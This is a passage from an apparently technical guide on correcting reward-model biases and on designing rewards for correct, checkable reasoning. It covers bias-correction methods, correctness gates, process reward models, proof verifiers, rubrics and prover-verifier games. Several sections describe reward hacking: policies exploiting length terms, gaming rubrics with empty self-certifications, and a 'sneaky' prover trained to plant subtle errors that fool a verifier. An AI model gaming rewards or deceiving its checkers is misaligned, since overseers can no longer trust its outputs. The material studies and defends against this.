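Shinoda and colleagues developed CIRM, which identifies neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with a superficial feature of the answer. The features are length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM fixes these neurons at their median values from 500 examples, so their activity is the same for long and short answers. The method changes less than 2% of all neurons.

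CIRM avoided the large losses that calibration caused on the Easy part of RM-Bench, but it also did very little to correct the preference for length. FsfairX went from 88.4% to 89.0% on the Easy part and from 49.8% to 49.0% on the Hard part. GRM lost 0.5 points on the Easy part and gained 1.9 on the Hard part. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both models.

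The policies trained with it did improve. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Their answers stayed about the same length, so cutting text probably explains little of the improvement.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes much larger corrections while changing only the reward model's last layer. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user).

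The method has three steps:

1. It learns which internal patterns go with each attribute, from measured differences between answers and, for most attributes, from rewrites that increase or reduce it.
2. It works out a change to the last layer for each attribute. The change is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.
3. For a new dataset, it checks which attributes affect the scores most and combines the changes for those attributes.

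At full strength, a single change is the same calculation as the activation repair. The main additions are choosing the strength and which biases to correct. The third step needs answers from the new dataset but no preference labels. With 100 answers, its choice matched the one made with the full set 89% of the time.

To test the method on real human preferences, Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from votes on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

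The five original reward models agreed with people on only 32.8% of these pairs on average. BiasReducer raised this to 50.8%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 37.6%. One Mistral-based model improved from 20.3% to 56.1%. These are large gains, although an average of 50.8% is still only about what guessing would achieve.

A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test. The test can therefore show that BiasReducer weakened a preference for long, heavily formatted answers, but not that the method kept a preference for useful explanations. Lamparth and colleagues make the same objection to another study's test, which also used only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. Developers also need a matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

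The results from policy training are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, one with the original Mistral-based reward model and one with the corrected version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of both policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 285 |
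| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 291 |

Unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy also fell for both policies. These results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they come from answers the trained policies wrote. However, the comparison doesn't include stated confidence or accuracy on questions with known answers, the two measures that worsened in the experiment with the length penalty.

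### What to measure before and after a correction

Before changing a reward model, a developer should record how its scores correlate with length within each prompt, and measure its accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is better. The developer should also record the spread of the scores, because a correction can change it without changing the rankings. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes twice as strong relative to the reward, so the policy learns less.

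The developer should then train the same starting policy with each reward model, the original and the corrected, or at least use each to select among the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with two or more starting policies from different model families. The comparison should cover correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not use the same standard as the reward model.

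Sycophancy belongs on the list because agreeing often takes fewer words. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which the poster was at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and posts. Their own length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, but another policy might well learn to shorten its responses by agreeing.

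If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full version was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something valuable along with the bias.

The benchmarks above score whole answers, so the developer also has to look at the explanations directly. Annotators can compare answers from before and after the correction, without knowing which is which, and mark missing steps and unnecessary text for a stated reader. A good correction reduces the unnecessary text without increasing the number of missing steps. If the answer to the shop assistant shrinks from three sentences to "$75.", the average length will improve, but the assistant can no longer check the till.

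## Combining correctness and sound reasoning in one reward

A reward model with no length bias can still give a wrong answer a high score because the explanation reads well. If the question has a known answer, the developer can add a final-answer check to the reward. The developer then has to decide how to combine the check with the reasoning score.

### Weighted sums and correctness gates

The obvious way is to add them. Let *correct* be 1 or 0, and let *reasoning* be a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the explanation. A weighted sum might be:

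Reward = 0.4 × correct + 0.6 × reasoning

A correctness gate gives credit for reasoning only if the final answer is right:

Reward = correct × (0.4 + 0.6 × reasoning)

The table applies both methods to the five answers to the $80 question. The reasoning scores are made up to represent a judge that scores clear writing highly and misses the error in the fluent answer.

| Answer | Correct | Reasoning | Weighted sum | Gate |
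|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Well-reasoned | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Right for a wrong reason | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fluent but wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the fluent wrong answer above "$75." The gate gives it nothing and leaves the other four scores unchanged.

A developer could also fix this ranking by giving correctness more than half of the weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the terse answer gets 0.60 and the fluent one 0.32. But on questions that the policy always gets wrong, the sum still rewards the more fluent answer. Suppose the policy writes two answers, a bare "$80." and the fluent explanation of why the price is $80. GRPO compares answers within the group, so the fluent one gets an advantage of +1 and the bare one −1, whatever the weights. Training then makes persuasive explanations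 of the wrong price more likely. With the gate, both answers get 0 and the policy doesn't change.

This is also the main drawback of a gate. An answer that correctly works out the $60 and the $15 but adds them up to $85 gets the same 0 as the answer about cancelling changes, so the policy gets no credit for being nearly right.

A gate doesn't make the reasoning score more accurate either. The answer with the false $5 rule still gets 0.70, well above the terse answer, because its final price is right. The developer needs a better way to score the reasoning to fix that.

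### A gate with matched steps

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a gate to train models on questions about images, such as diagrams and charts. For each training problem they keep a reference solution, using only steps already labelled as correct. The policy writes numbered steps in its reasoning trace, each with its own result, and then gives a final answer separately. Simple rules compare the results of its steps with those in the reference, in order. The reward is:

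Reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × matched × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

*Matched* is the share of the policy's steps whose results appear in the reference. *Format* is 1 if the output has the required layout, and *consistent* is 1 if the last step's result equals the final answer. Each is otherwise 0. Because *correct* multiplies the whole last term, a wrong answer can't get a reward above 0.10, however many of its steps match.

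Suppose the reference for the $80 question has the results $60, $15 and $75. If we write several solutions in the required layout, the formula gives these rewards:

| Solution | Results of its steps | Matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-reasoned | $60, $15, $75 | 3 of 3 | 1.21 |
| Terse, as a single step | $75 | 1 of 1 | 1.21 |
| Right for a wrong reason | $5, $75 | 1 of 2 | 0.78 |
| Valid shortcut (0.75 × 1.25 = 0.9375, then × $80) | 0.9375, $75 | 1 of 2 | 0.78 |
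| Fluent but wrong | $80 | 0 of 1 | 0.10 |

The gate works as intended on the fluent answer. Irrelevant steps also lower the reward, which discourages padding. But missing steps do not lower it, because the formula divides by the number of steps the policy wrote, not the number in the reference. A single step that states $75 gets the same reward as the full solution. The valid shortcut gets the same reward as the $5 rule because the rules compare only results, not the reasoning behind them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative may receive incomplete credit, and they treat a match as agreement with the reference rather than proof of sound reasoning.

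The full training method raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points over the starting models. This gain is weak evidence for the gate itself, because the method also included worked examples and exercises in finding errors, and the researchers did not compare the gate with a weighted sum or a plain correctness reward. None of the benchmarks measured the quality of the reasoning.

### Putting the objectives in order

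Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Cohere model on mathematics with three objectives: correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. A Gemma 4 model judged reasoning quality without being given the correct answer. It read the reasoning trace and final answer, then scored the validity of the derivation, independent checking, clarity and efficiency.

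The table shows the results on three sets of competition problems.

| Training method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1% | 0.719 |
| Sum with equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 |
| Sum with 25 times more weight on correctness | 70.0% | 0.717 |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.739 |
| Lexicographic distillation | 74.5% | 0.772 |

With equal weights, accuracy and reasoning quality both fell, even though the reward included both. The average output shrank from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens, and Jang and colleagues think the policy was exploiting the length term. Before summing the objectives, they rescale each one to the same spread within a group of answers, so a modest difference in length can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

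The gated reward adds the scores without this rescaling, so we can't tell how much of its advantage over the sums comes from the gate.

Lexicographic distillation keeps the idea of a gate but doesn't combine the scores into one number. The researchers first train two specialist models, one for correctness and reasoning and another for conciseness. They check each of the student model's answers for correctness, then reasoning, then conciseness. The first objective that the answer fails determines which specialist corrects it, word by word. An answer fails on correctness if it is wrong, and on reasoning or conciseness if it scores below the average for its group. If it passes all three, the student gets no correction. The method also removes parts of a correction that conflict with a higher-priority specialist.

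The fluent wrong answer would go to the specialist in correctness and reasoning, however short it was. The answer "$75." would also go to that specialist if its reasoning score was below average. This avoids the main drawback of a gated reward, because the student gets a correction even when every answer in the group is wrong.

But a strict order gives the student few corrections on later objectives, because an answer reaches them only after passing all the earlier ones. With four specialists and five objectives, the student kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and in valid derivations, but ended up slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and at efficiency. The evidence comes from only one company's model and data, and the researchers repeated the training with different seeds only for the version with two specialists.

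### Scoring each step

A reasoning score can rate each step of an explanation separately. Two early studies of this approach are *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues. Developers call a model that scores steps a process reward model. When each step has its own label, the $5 rule counts as wrong even though the answer after it is right.

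Step labels are expensive if people write them, so later researchers automated the work. One way is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Nearly every continuation from the false rule "always costs the shop $5" would reach $75, so the rule would get a high score.

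Developers still use step scores to choose among solutions and as a training reward. StructReward also gets its reference steps from a dataset with step labels. But Pandit and colleagues report that using step scores as a training reward has brought only limited improvement over using scores for whole solutions.

Their own study tests whether models can judge steps in hard proofs. They collected 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Experts then labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took over 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

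Averaging step scores is risky. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were labeled correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout, so a reward that averaged the steps would have given substantial credit to invalid proofs.

The researchers tested 29 models as verifiers and scored them with balanced F1, the harmonic mean of how often a verifier accepts correct work and how often it rejects incorrect work. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 10% of incorrect ones scores 18 out of 100. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 52.5, which would make the failure to reject incorrect steps less obvious.

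The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark, but 37.3 on the new one. Weak verifiers marked almost every step as correct. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 85.8 at labelling steps and 69.7 at finding the first error.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step. The $5 rule has the same fault. A verifier can refute that rule with one more sum, but finding a counterexample in an olympiad proof is much harder.

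The verifier labelled steps better when it reasoned for longer. The score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9 at its highest reasoning setting. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference.

### Scoring whole proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with a reward for the whole argument instead of the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, score each proof on three levels:

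- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

If a problem asks for an answer, the solution also has to prove that the answer is right. On this scale, the well-reasoned answer to the $80 question would probably get 1. "The cut leaves $60, so the price is now $75" might get 0.5, because it omits the $15 rise. The other four answers should all get 0, including the terse "$75.", which still gets some credit under a correctness gate. This stricter standard suits a student learning to write proofs but not a shopper.

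Experts scored a sample of proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores. The verifier first writes an analysis listing any faults and then gives its own score. If the output has the right format, its reward is:

Verifier's reward = 1 − |its score − expert's score|

This leaves a loophole because nothing checks the listed faults. Suppose an expert gives the $5 rule a 0. A verifier that also gives 0 but claims the final price should be $80 gets the full reward of 1. Judges trained only on preference verdicts have the same weakness.

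Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by having experts rate the verifier's analyses and training a second model to predict those ratings. This model checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating, so an invented fault lowers the reward even if the score is right.

On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. The improvement is probably real, but the second model produced both these ratings and the training reward. The verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that this model rates highly, so new expert ratings would have been better evidence.

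### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The researchers then used the verifier to train a policy that writes proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tends to call it correct, even when the verifier easily finds flaws. So the policy has to write its own analysis and score after the proof, and the reward covers both:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment

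The self-assessment term is the second model's rating of the analysis times the result of subtracting the gap between the policy's score and the verifier's from 1. The table shows the reward when that rating is always 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A proof worth 0.5 earns a reward of 0.38. An honest self-assessment adds 0.24, while claiming the proof is perfect adds only 0.12. In practice, the second model should also give a low rating to an analysis that overlooks real faults, which would further reduce the reward for the false claim.

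This reward is a weighted sum, and a policy gets 0.24 for correctly rating its own proof as worthless. But moving up one level on the proof scale adds 0.38, more than the whole self-assessment is worth, so a policy can't gain by writing a worse proof and rating it accurately.

Mathematical experts graded the final model's best proofs on three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

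These results are strong, and the experts judged the arguments themselves, but the results came from a compute-intensive search. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then ran up to 16 rounds of revision. The researchers did not train a comparison model without the self-assessment term or the second check, so we don't know how much either contributed to the competition results. The experts graded rigour, and a rigorous proof can still be hard for a student to follow.

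### Requiring every check to accept

A single run of a verifier can miss an error that another run would catch. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs its verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. The paper uses this rule to grade models on 245 university-level proof problems, not to train a policy, but a developer could use it in a reward.

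They tested the rule on 94 proofs that experts had already judged:

| | One check | All eight must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% |

The rule caught more bad proofs and rejected few good ones, but there were so few proofs that the differences involve only a handful of them.

Eight runs of the same verifier are worth much less than eight independent checks. If the runs made independent mistakes, almost no invalid proof would pass all eight, and only about 19% of valid proofs would (0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19). Instead, 15% of the invalid proofs and 79% of the valid ones passed all eight. The runs evidently tend to make the same mistakes, so a check by a different model might add more than a ninth run.

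Kong and colleagues also found that rewarding the verifier's analysis as well as its verdict improved its verdicts. The verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs when they rewarded both and 67.3% when they rewarded only the verdict. Recent models still reject many invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. On the full set of 888 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% with an analysis that agreed sufficiently with the experts'.

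A policy trained with an overly strict verifier would probably learn to spell out steps that its readers don't need. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict in 94 of those cases, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

### Rubrics for answers without one correct result

The shop's owner might ask, "Should I cut the price by 25% for a sale and raise it by 25% afterwards?" A final-answer check can't score the reply, because good advice could be either yes or no. Developers can instead use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the weights.

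*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, describes the final-answer check as the simplest rubric, which has one criterion with a weight of 1. Adding criteria lets the reward cover several aspects of quality, some of them subjective.

Here is a possible rubric for the owner's question, with two answers. Answer A is "The two changes cancel, so you lose nothing in the long run. The sale should bring in new customers, so go ahead." Answer B is "You would end up $5 below today's price."

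| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the item ends up $5 cheaper than before | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says that getting back to $80 takes a rise of a third | 3 | No | No |
| Considers whether the sale would attract customers | 2 | Yes | No |
| Makes a recommendation and gives a reason | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A rubric is a weighted sum, so it can have the same flaw as the first formula in this section. Answer A scores higher even though its advice is based on a false claim. The developer can fix this the same way, by making one criterion a gate, such as "makes no false claim about the final price", and giving a reward of 0 to any answer that fails it.

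Good rubrics can take a lot of work. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues published in May 2025 and which contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context. A model with a high average rubric score can therefore still give answers that would be dangerous to follow.

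Rubrics can also help where a final answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses them to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that a final-answer check would accept. For the $80 question, the criterion could be "states no rule that fails at other prices". The survey also cites a study in which training with answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone.

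### How policies game rubrics

Policies can exploit a rubric as they can any other reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that certify their own quality. Suppose that early in training an answer gets 0.50 from true quality and 0.10 from bias. If quality later falls to 0.45 while bias rises to 0.30, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and training appears to be working.

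*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews early signs of this, including policies that fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. In the owner's case, a policy might write "I have carefully considered whether the sale would attract customers" and say nothing more about them, and a careless judge would mark the third criterion as met. DeepSeekMath-V2 also has the policy evaluate its own work, but it rewards the evaluation only to the extent that it agrees with the verifier and passes the second check.

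According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies can learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list of criteria.

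Rubric Dropout also includes a way to detect gaming. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger model from a different family both grade the policy's answers to new kinds of prompts. The researchers record how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's, and how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. A gap that grows during training suggests gaming, since a judge that is always slightly generous would produce a constant gap.

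The stronger judge can be wrong too. If both judges accept the empty sentence about customers, the gap between them won't grow, so the developer still needs people to mark a sample of the answers.

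## Training for explanations that can be checked

If the judge stays fixed while the policy learns, the policy has time to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead retrained the judge several times on wrong solutions written to fool it. They call the judge a verifier and the policy a prover. The verifier was much smaller than the prover, and the researchers hoped that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and tested the method on grade-school mathematics.

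### What rewarding only correct answers did

The researchers first trained a prover with PPO and a reward for the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. Aryabhata 2 was trained with a similar reward, but its visible answers became too short.

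To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to mark each one true or false. The contractors saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had to judge each solution as a whole, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements, leaving out four people who did no better than chance.

The contractors reliably told correct from incorrect solutions when the starting prover had written them. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained prover. The decline was largest on questions that the prover could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

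Some of this decline probably comes from length, since a contractor who can't finish reading in 45 seconds has to guess. The experiment didn't measure how well people would do with more time.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability with two conditions. The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right.

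- Completeness: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier scores it 1.
- Soundness: the verifier scores 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

A verifier fails soundness if it accepts everything and completeness if it rejects everything. Soundness is much harder to establish than accuracy on a test set, because it covers wrong solutions that nobody has written yet. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited amount of training.

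Neither condition requires an explanation. A verifier that can solve the $80 question itself could accept "$75." and reject "$80." without reading one. The verifier therefore has to be too weak to solve the problems without the prover's steps.

The answer with the $5 rule still counts as correct here, although a verifier trained on many problems might learn to give lower scores to answers that use such a rule.

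### The training loop

The researchers split the training problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round then has four steps:

1. They collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. They train a new verifier to score the correct solutions higher. The loss is a version of the Bradley-Terry one, but the labels come from known answers instead of people's preferences.
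3. They train a new prover against this verifier, giving it one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a high reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the mix for the next verifier.

One language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. The sneaky prompt tells it to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point the flaw out.

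The verifier needs the sneaky solutions because a prover trained only to be correct makes only accidental mistakes. A verifier trained on these may learn that wrong solutions tend to look confused, and then accept the fluent answer about cancelling percentages. The sneaky prover is trained to exploit such weaknesses. Once it has written many fluent wrong solutions, the next verifier has to learn another way to tell them from correct ones, ideally by finding the false step. The helpful prover is then trained to convince a verifier that is harder to fool.

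Kirchner and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium of an idealised version of this game meets both conditions. The verifier moves first, with a strategy chosen to do as well as possible against the prover's best response. If some wrong solution could still fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would do worse than a perfect one. The proof assumes the provers can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

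For comparison, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded a single prover only for its verifier score. They retrained the verifier on the mistakes this prover made as it learned to exploit the score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. The human results come from a pilot study with design problems, so they are only weak evidence that the sneaky role is necessary.

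### Combining correctness with the verifier's score

The reward that worked best depends on the difference between a solution's verifier score and the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't.

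The researchers compared this with a correctness gate. The gated reward is the verifier's score if the solution suits the role, and −2 otherwise. The table applies both rewards to the five answers in the helpful role, with made-up verifier scores that average 0.6.

| Answer | Verifier's score | Minus the average | Relative reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-reasoned | 2.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | 2.0 |
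| Fluent but wrong | 1.5 | +0.9 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Right for a wrong reason | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Padded | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Terse | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the sneaky role, the relative reward for the first three answers would have the opposite sign, so the fluent wrong answer would get +0.9.

The relative reward prioritizes being convincing and gives the terse correct answer slightly less than the fluent wrong one, while the gate rewards every correct answer more than every wrong one. The gate also fits the proof's assumptions better, but it worked less well in training. The sneaky prover generally needed more training each round to fool the verifier under the relative reward, but not consistently under the gate.

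The researchers suspect that the gate pushed the two roles into different styles. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but took longer to become convincing. If its solutions also look different from the helpful prover's, the verifier can reject them by their style and never learn to check the steps.

To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had produced a solution. With the relative reward, the classifier separated the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but its accuracy was near chance throughout the last. With the gate, it could easily tell the roles apart in every round.

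The researchers tuned the training for the relative reward, reused some of those settings for the gate, and didn't test the gated version on people. The result also depends on having two opposing roles, so it isn't a reason to drop a gate from the rewards in the previous section.

### What people could judge

Over successive rounds with the relative reward, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The method therefore preserved legibility but did not improve it beyond its level before training. The contractors judged both correct and incorrect solutions, so they didn't become more accurate just by accepting more of them.

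The sneaky solutions became subtler. One from the first round, about three exams, gets 45 + 90, 3 × 60 and 150 − 110 all wrong. A later one is for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400. Its only error is to give 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Another solution from the same round is less subtle and counts 14 days from November 1 to February 28.

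GPT-4's ratings of short portions of these solutions fit this pattern. In later rounds, GPT-4 still rated the worst portion of a sneaky solution very low, but the average rating rose, so the faults had become concentrated in a smaller part of each solution.

People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, though they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. This result comes from the flawed pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the data. Practice should have made people better, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The claim that flaws hidden from a small verifier are also harder for people to see therefore has much weaker support than the result for the helpful prover.

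### How large should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used to pretrain it. Training went similarly with verifiers ranging from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and the prover wrote poor solutions. One solution contains a paragraph of promises to introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then turns a question about a father's age into a sum of dollars. A verifier this weak may not be able to check the steps at all, and padding apparently raised the prover's score.

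When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. They also note that better training settings might have helped at both extremes.

Within the useful range, larger verifiers were more robust. The researchers trained new provers solely to fool each verifier, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three still worked against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. But a verifier that can judge answers without the explanation gives the prover little reason to write a clear one, so developers can't choose a verifier on robustness alone.

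### The legibility tax

People can judge the helpful prover's solutions, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%.

Later rounds closed part of the gap, and a different design may narrow it further. The prover had no separate reasoning trace, so it had to work out the solution in the same text that explained it to the reader. A prover that could work in private first might lose less accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, while its solutions were still readable, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

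The experiment covers only grade-school word problems with known answers, which the training loop needs to label solutions for the verifier and to reward the prover. The training problems included 100,000 generated by ChatGPT, and the solutions follow fairly standard forms. A developer could train a model on such problems and hope that it also writes a checkable answer to the shop owner's question about a sale, but the researchers did not test this. They also measured only whether people could judge a solution, not whether it taught them how to solve the next problem.

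### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to make its working readable. Kim and Lee built a version of this in which they train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a checkable version with the same final answer.

Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. Under the original definition, a prover that ever gives a wrong answer isn't complete. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions, because a model can explain some answers well and still get others wrong.

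The translator also has two roles. In one, it has to kethe solver's answer. In the other, the sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns from both, as before.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is a much weaker condition than faithfulness to the reasoning that produced the answer.

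They used Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, for the solver and translator, and a smaller Qwen model for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that copied out the solver's whole solution would also keep its accuracy. It is harder to produce translations that people can check, and Kim and Lee did not run a human study to test this. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. Both results are encouraging, but they come from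 only two rounds.

The gap of nearly 35 points over the original method is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original method gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of the low accuracy.

A problem also arises when the solver is wrong, because the translator still has to support the solver's answer, such as a price of $80. Kim and Lee try to discourage persuasive translations in these cases. They rescale the verifier's scores for a group of four translations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps the solver's answer and has a rescaled score of 1.2 gets a reward of −1.2.

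But a translation that scores at or below the average gets −2, and with four translations a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7. So a translation that makes the solver's mistake obvious will usually get a lower reward than one that hides it fairly well. The formula discourages the most convincing version of a wrong answer, but still favours translations that are somewhat more convincing than average. Rewarding scores above the average less than scores below it would fit the purpose better.

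### Should the reward cover the reasoning trace?

The prover in the 2024 experiment wrote its reasoning and its answer as a single text, so its reward necessarily shaped its reasoning. Current reasoning models write a trace separate from the answer that the reader sees, so developers can choose to reward the trace, the answer, or both.

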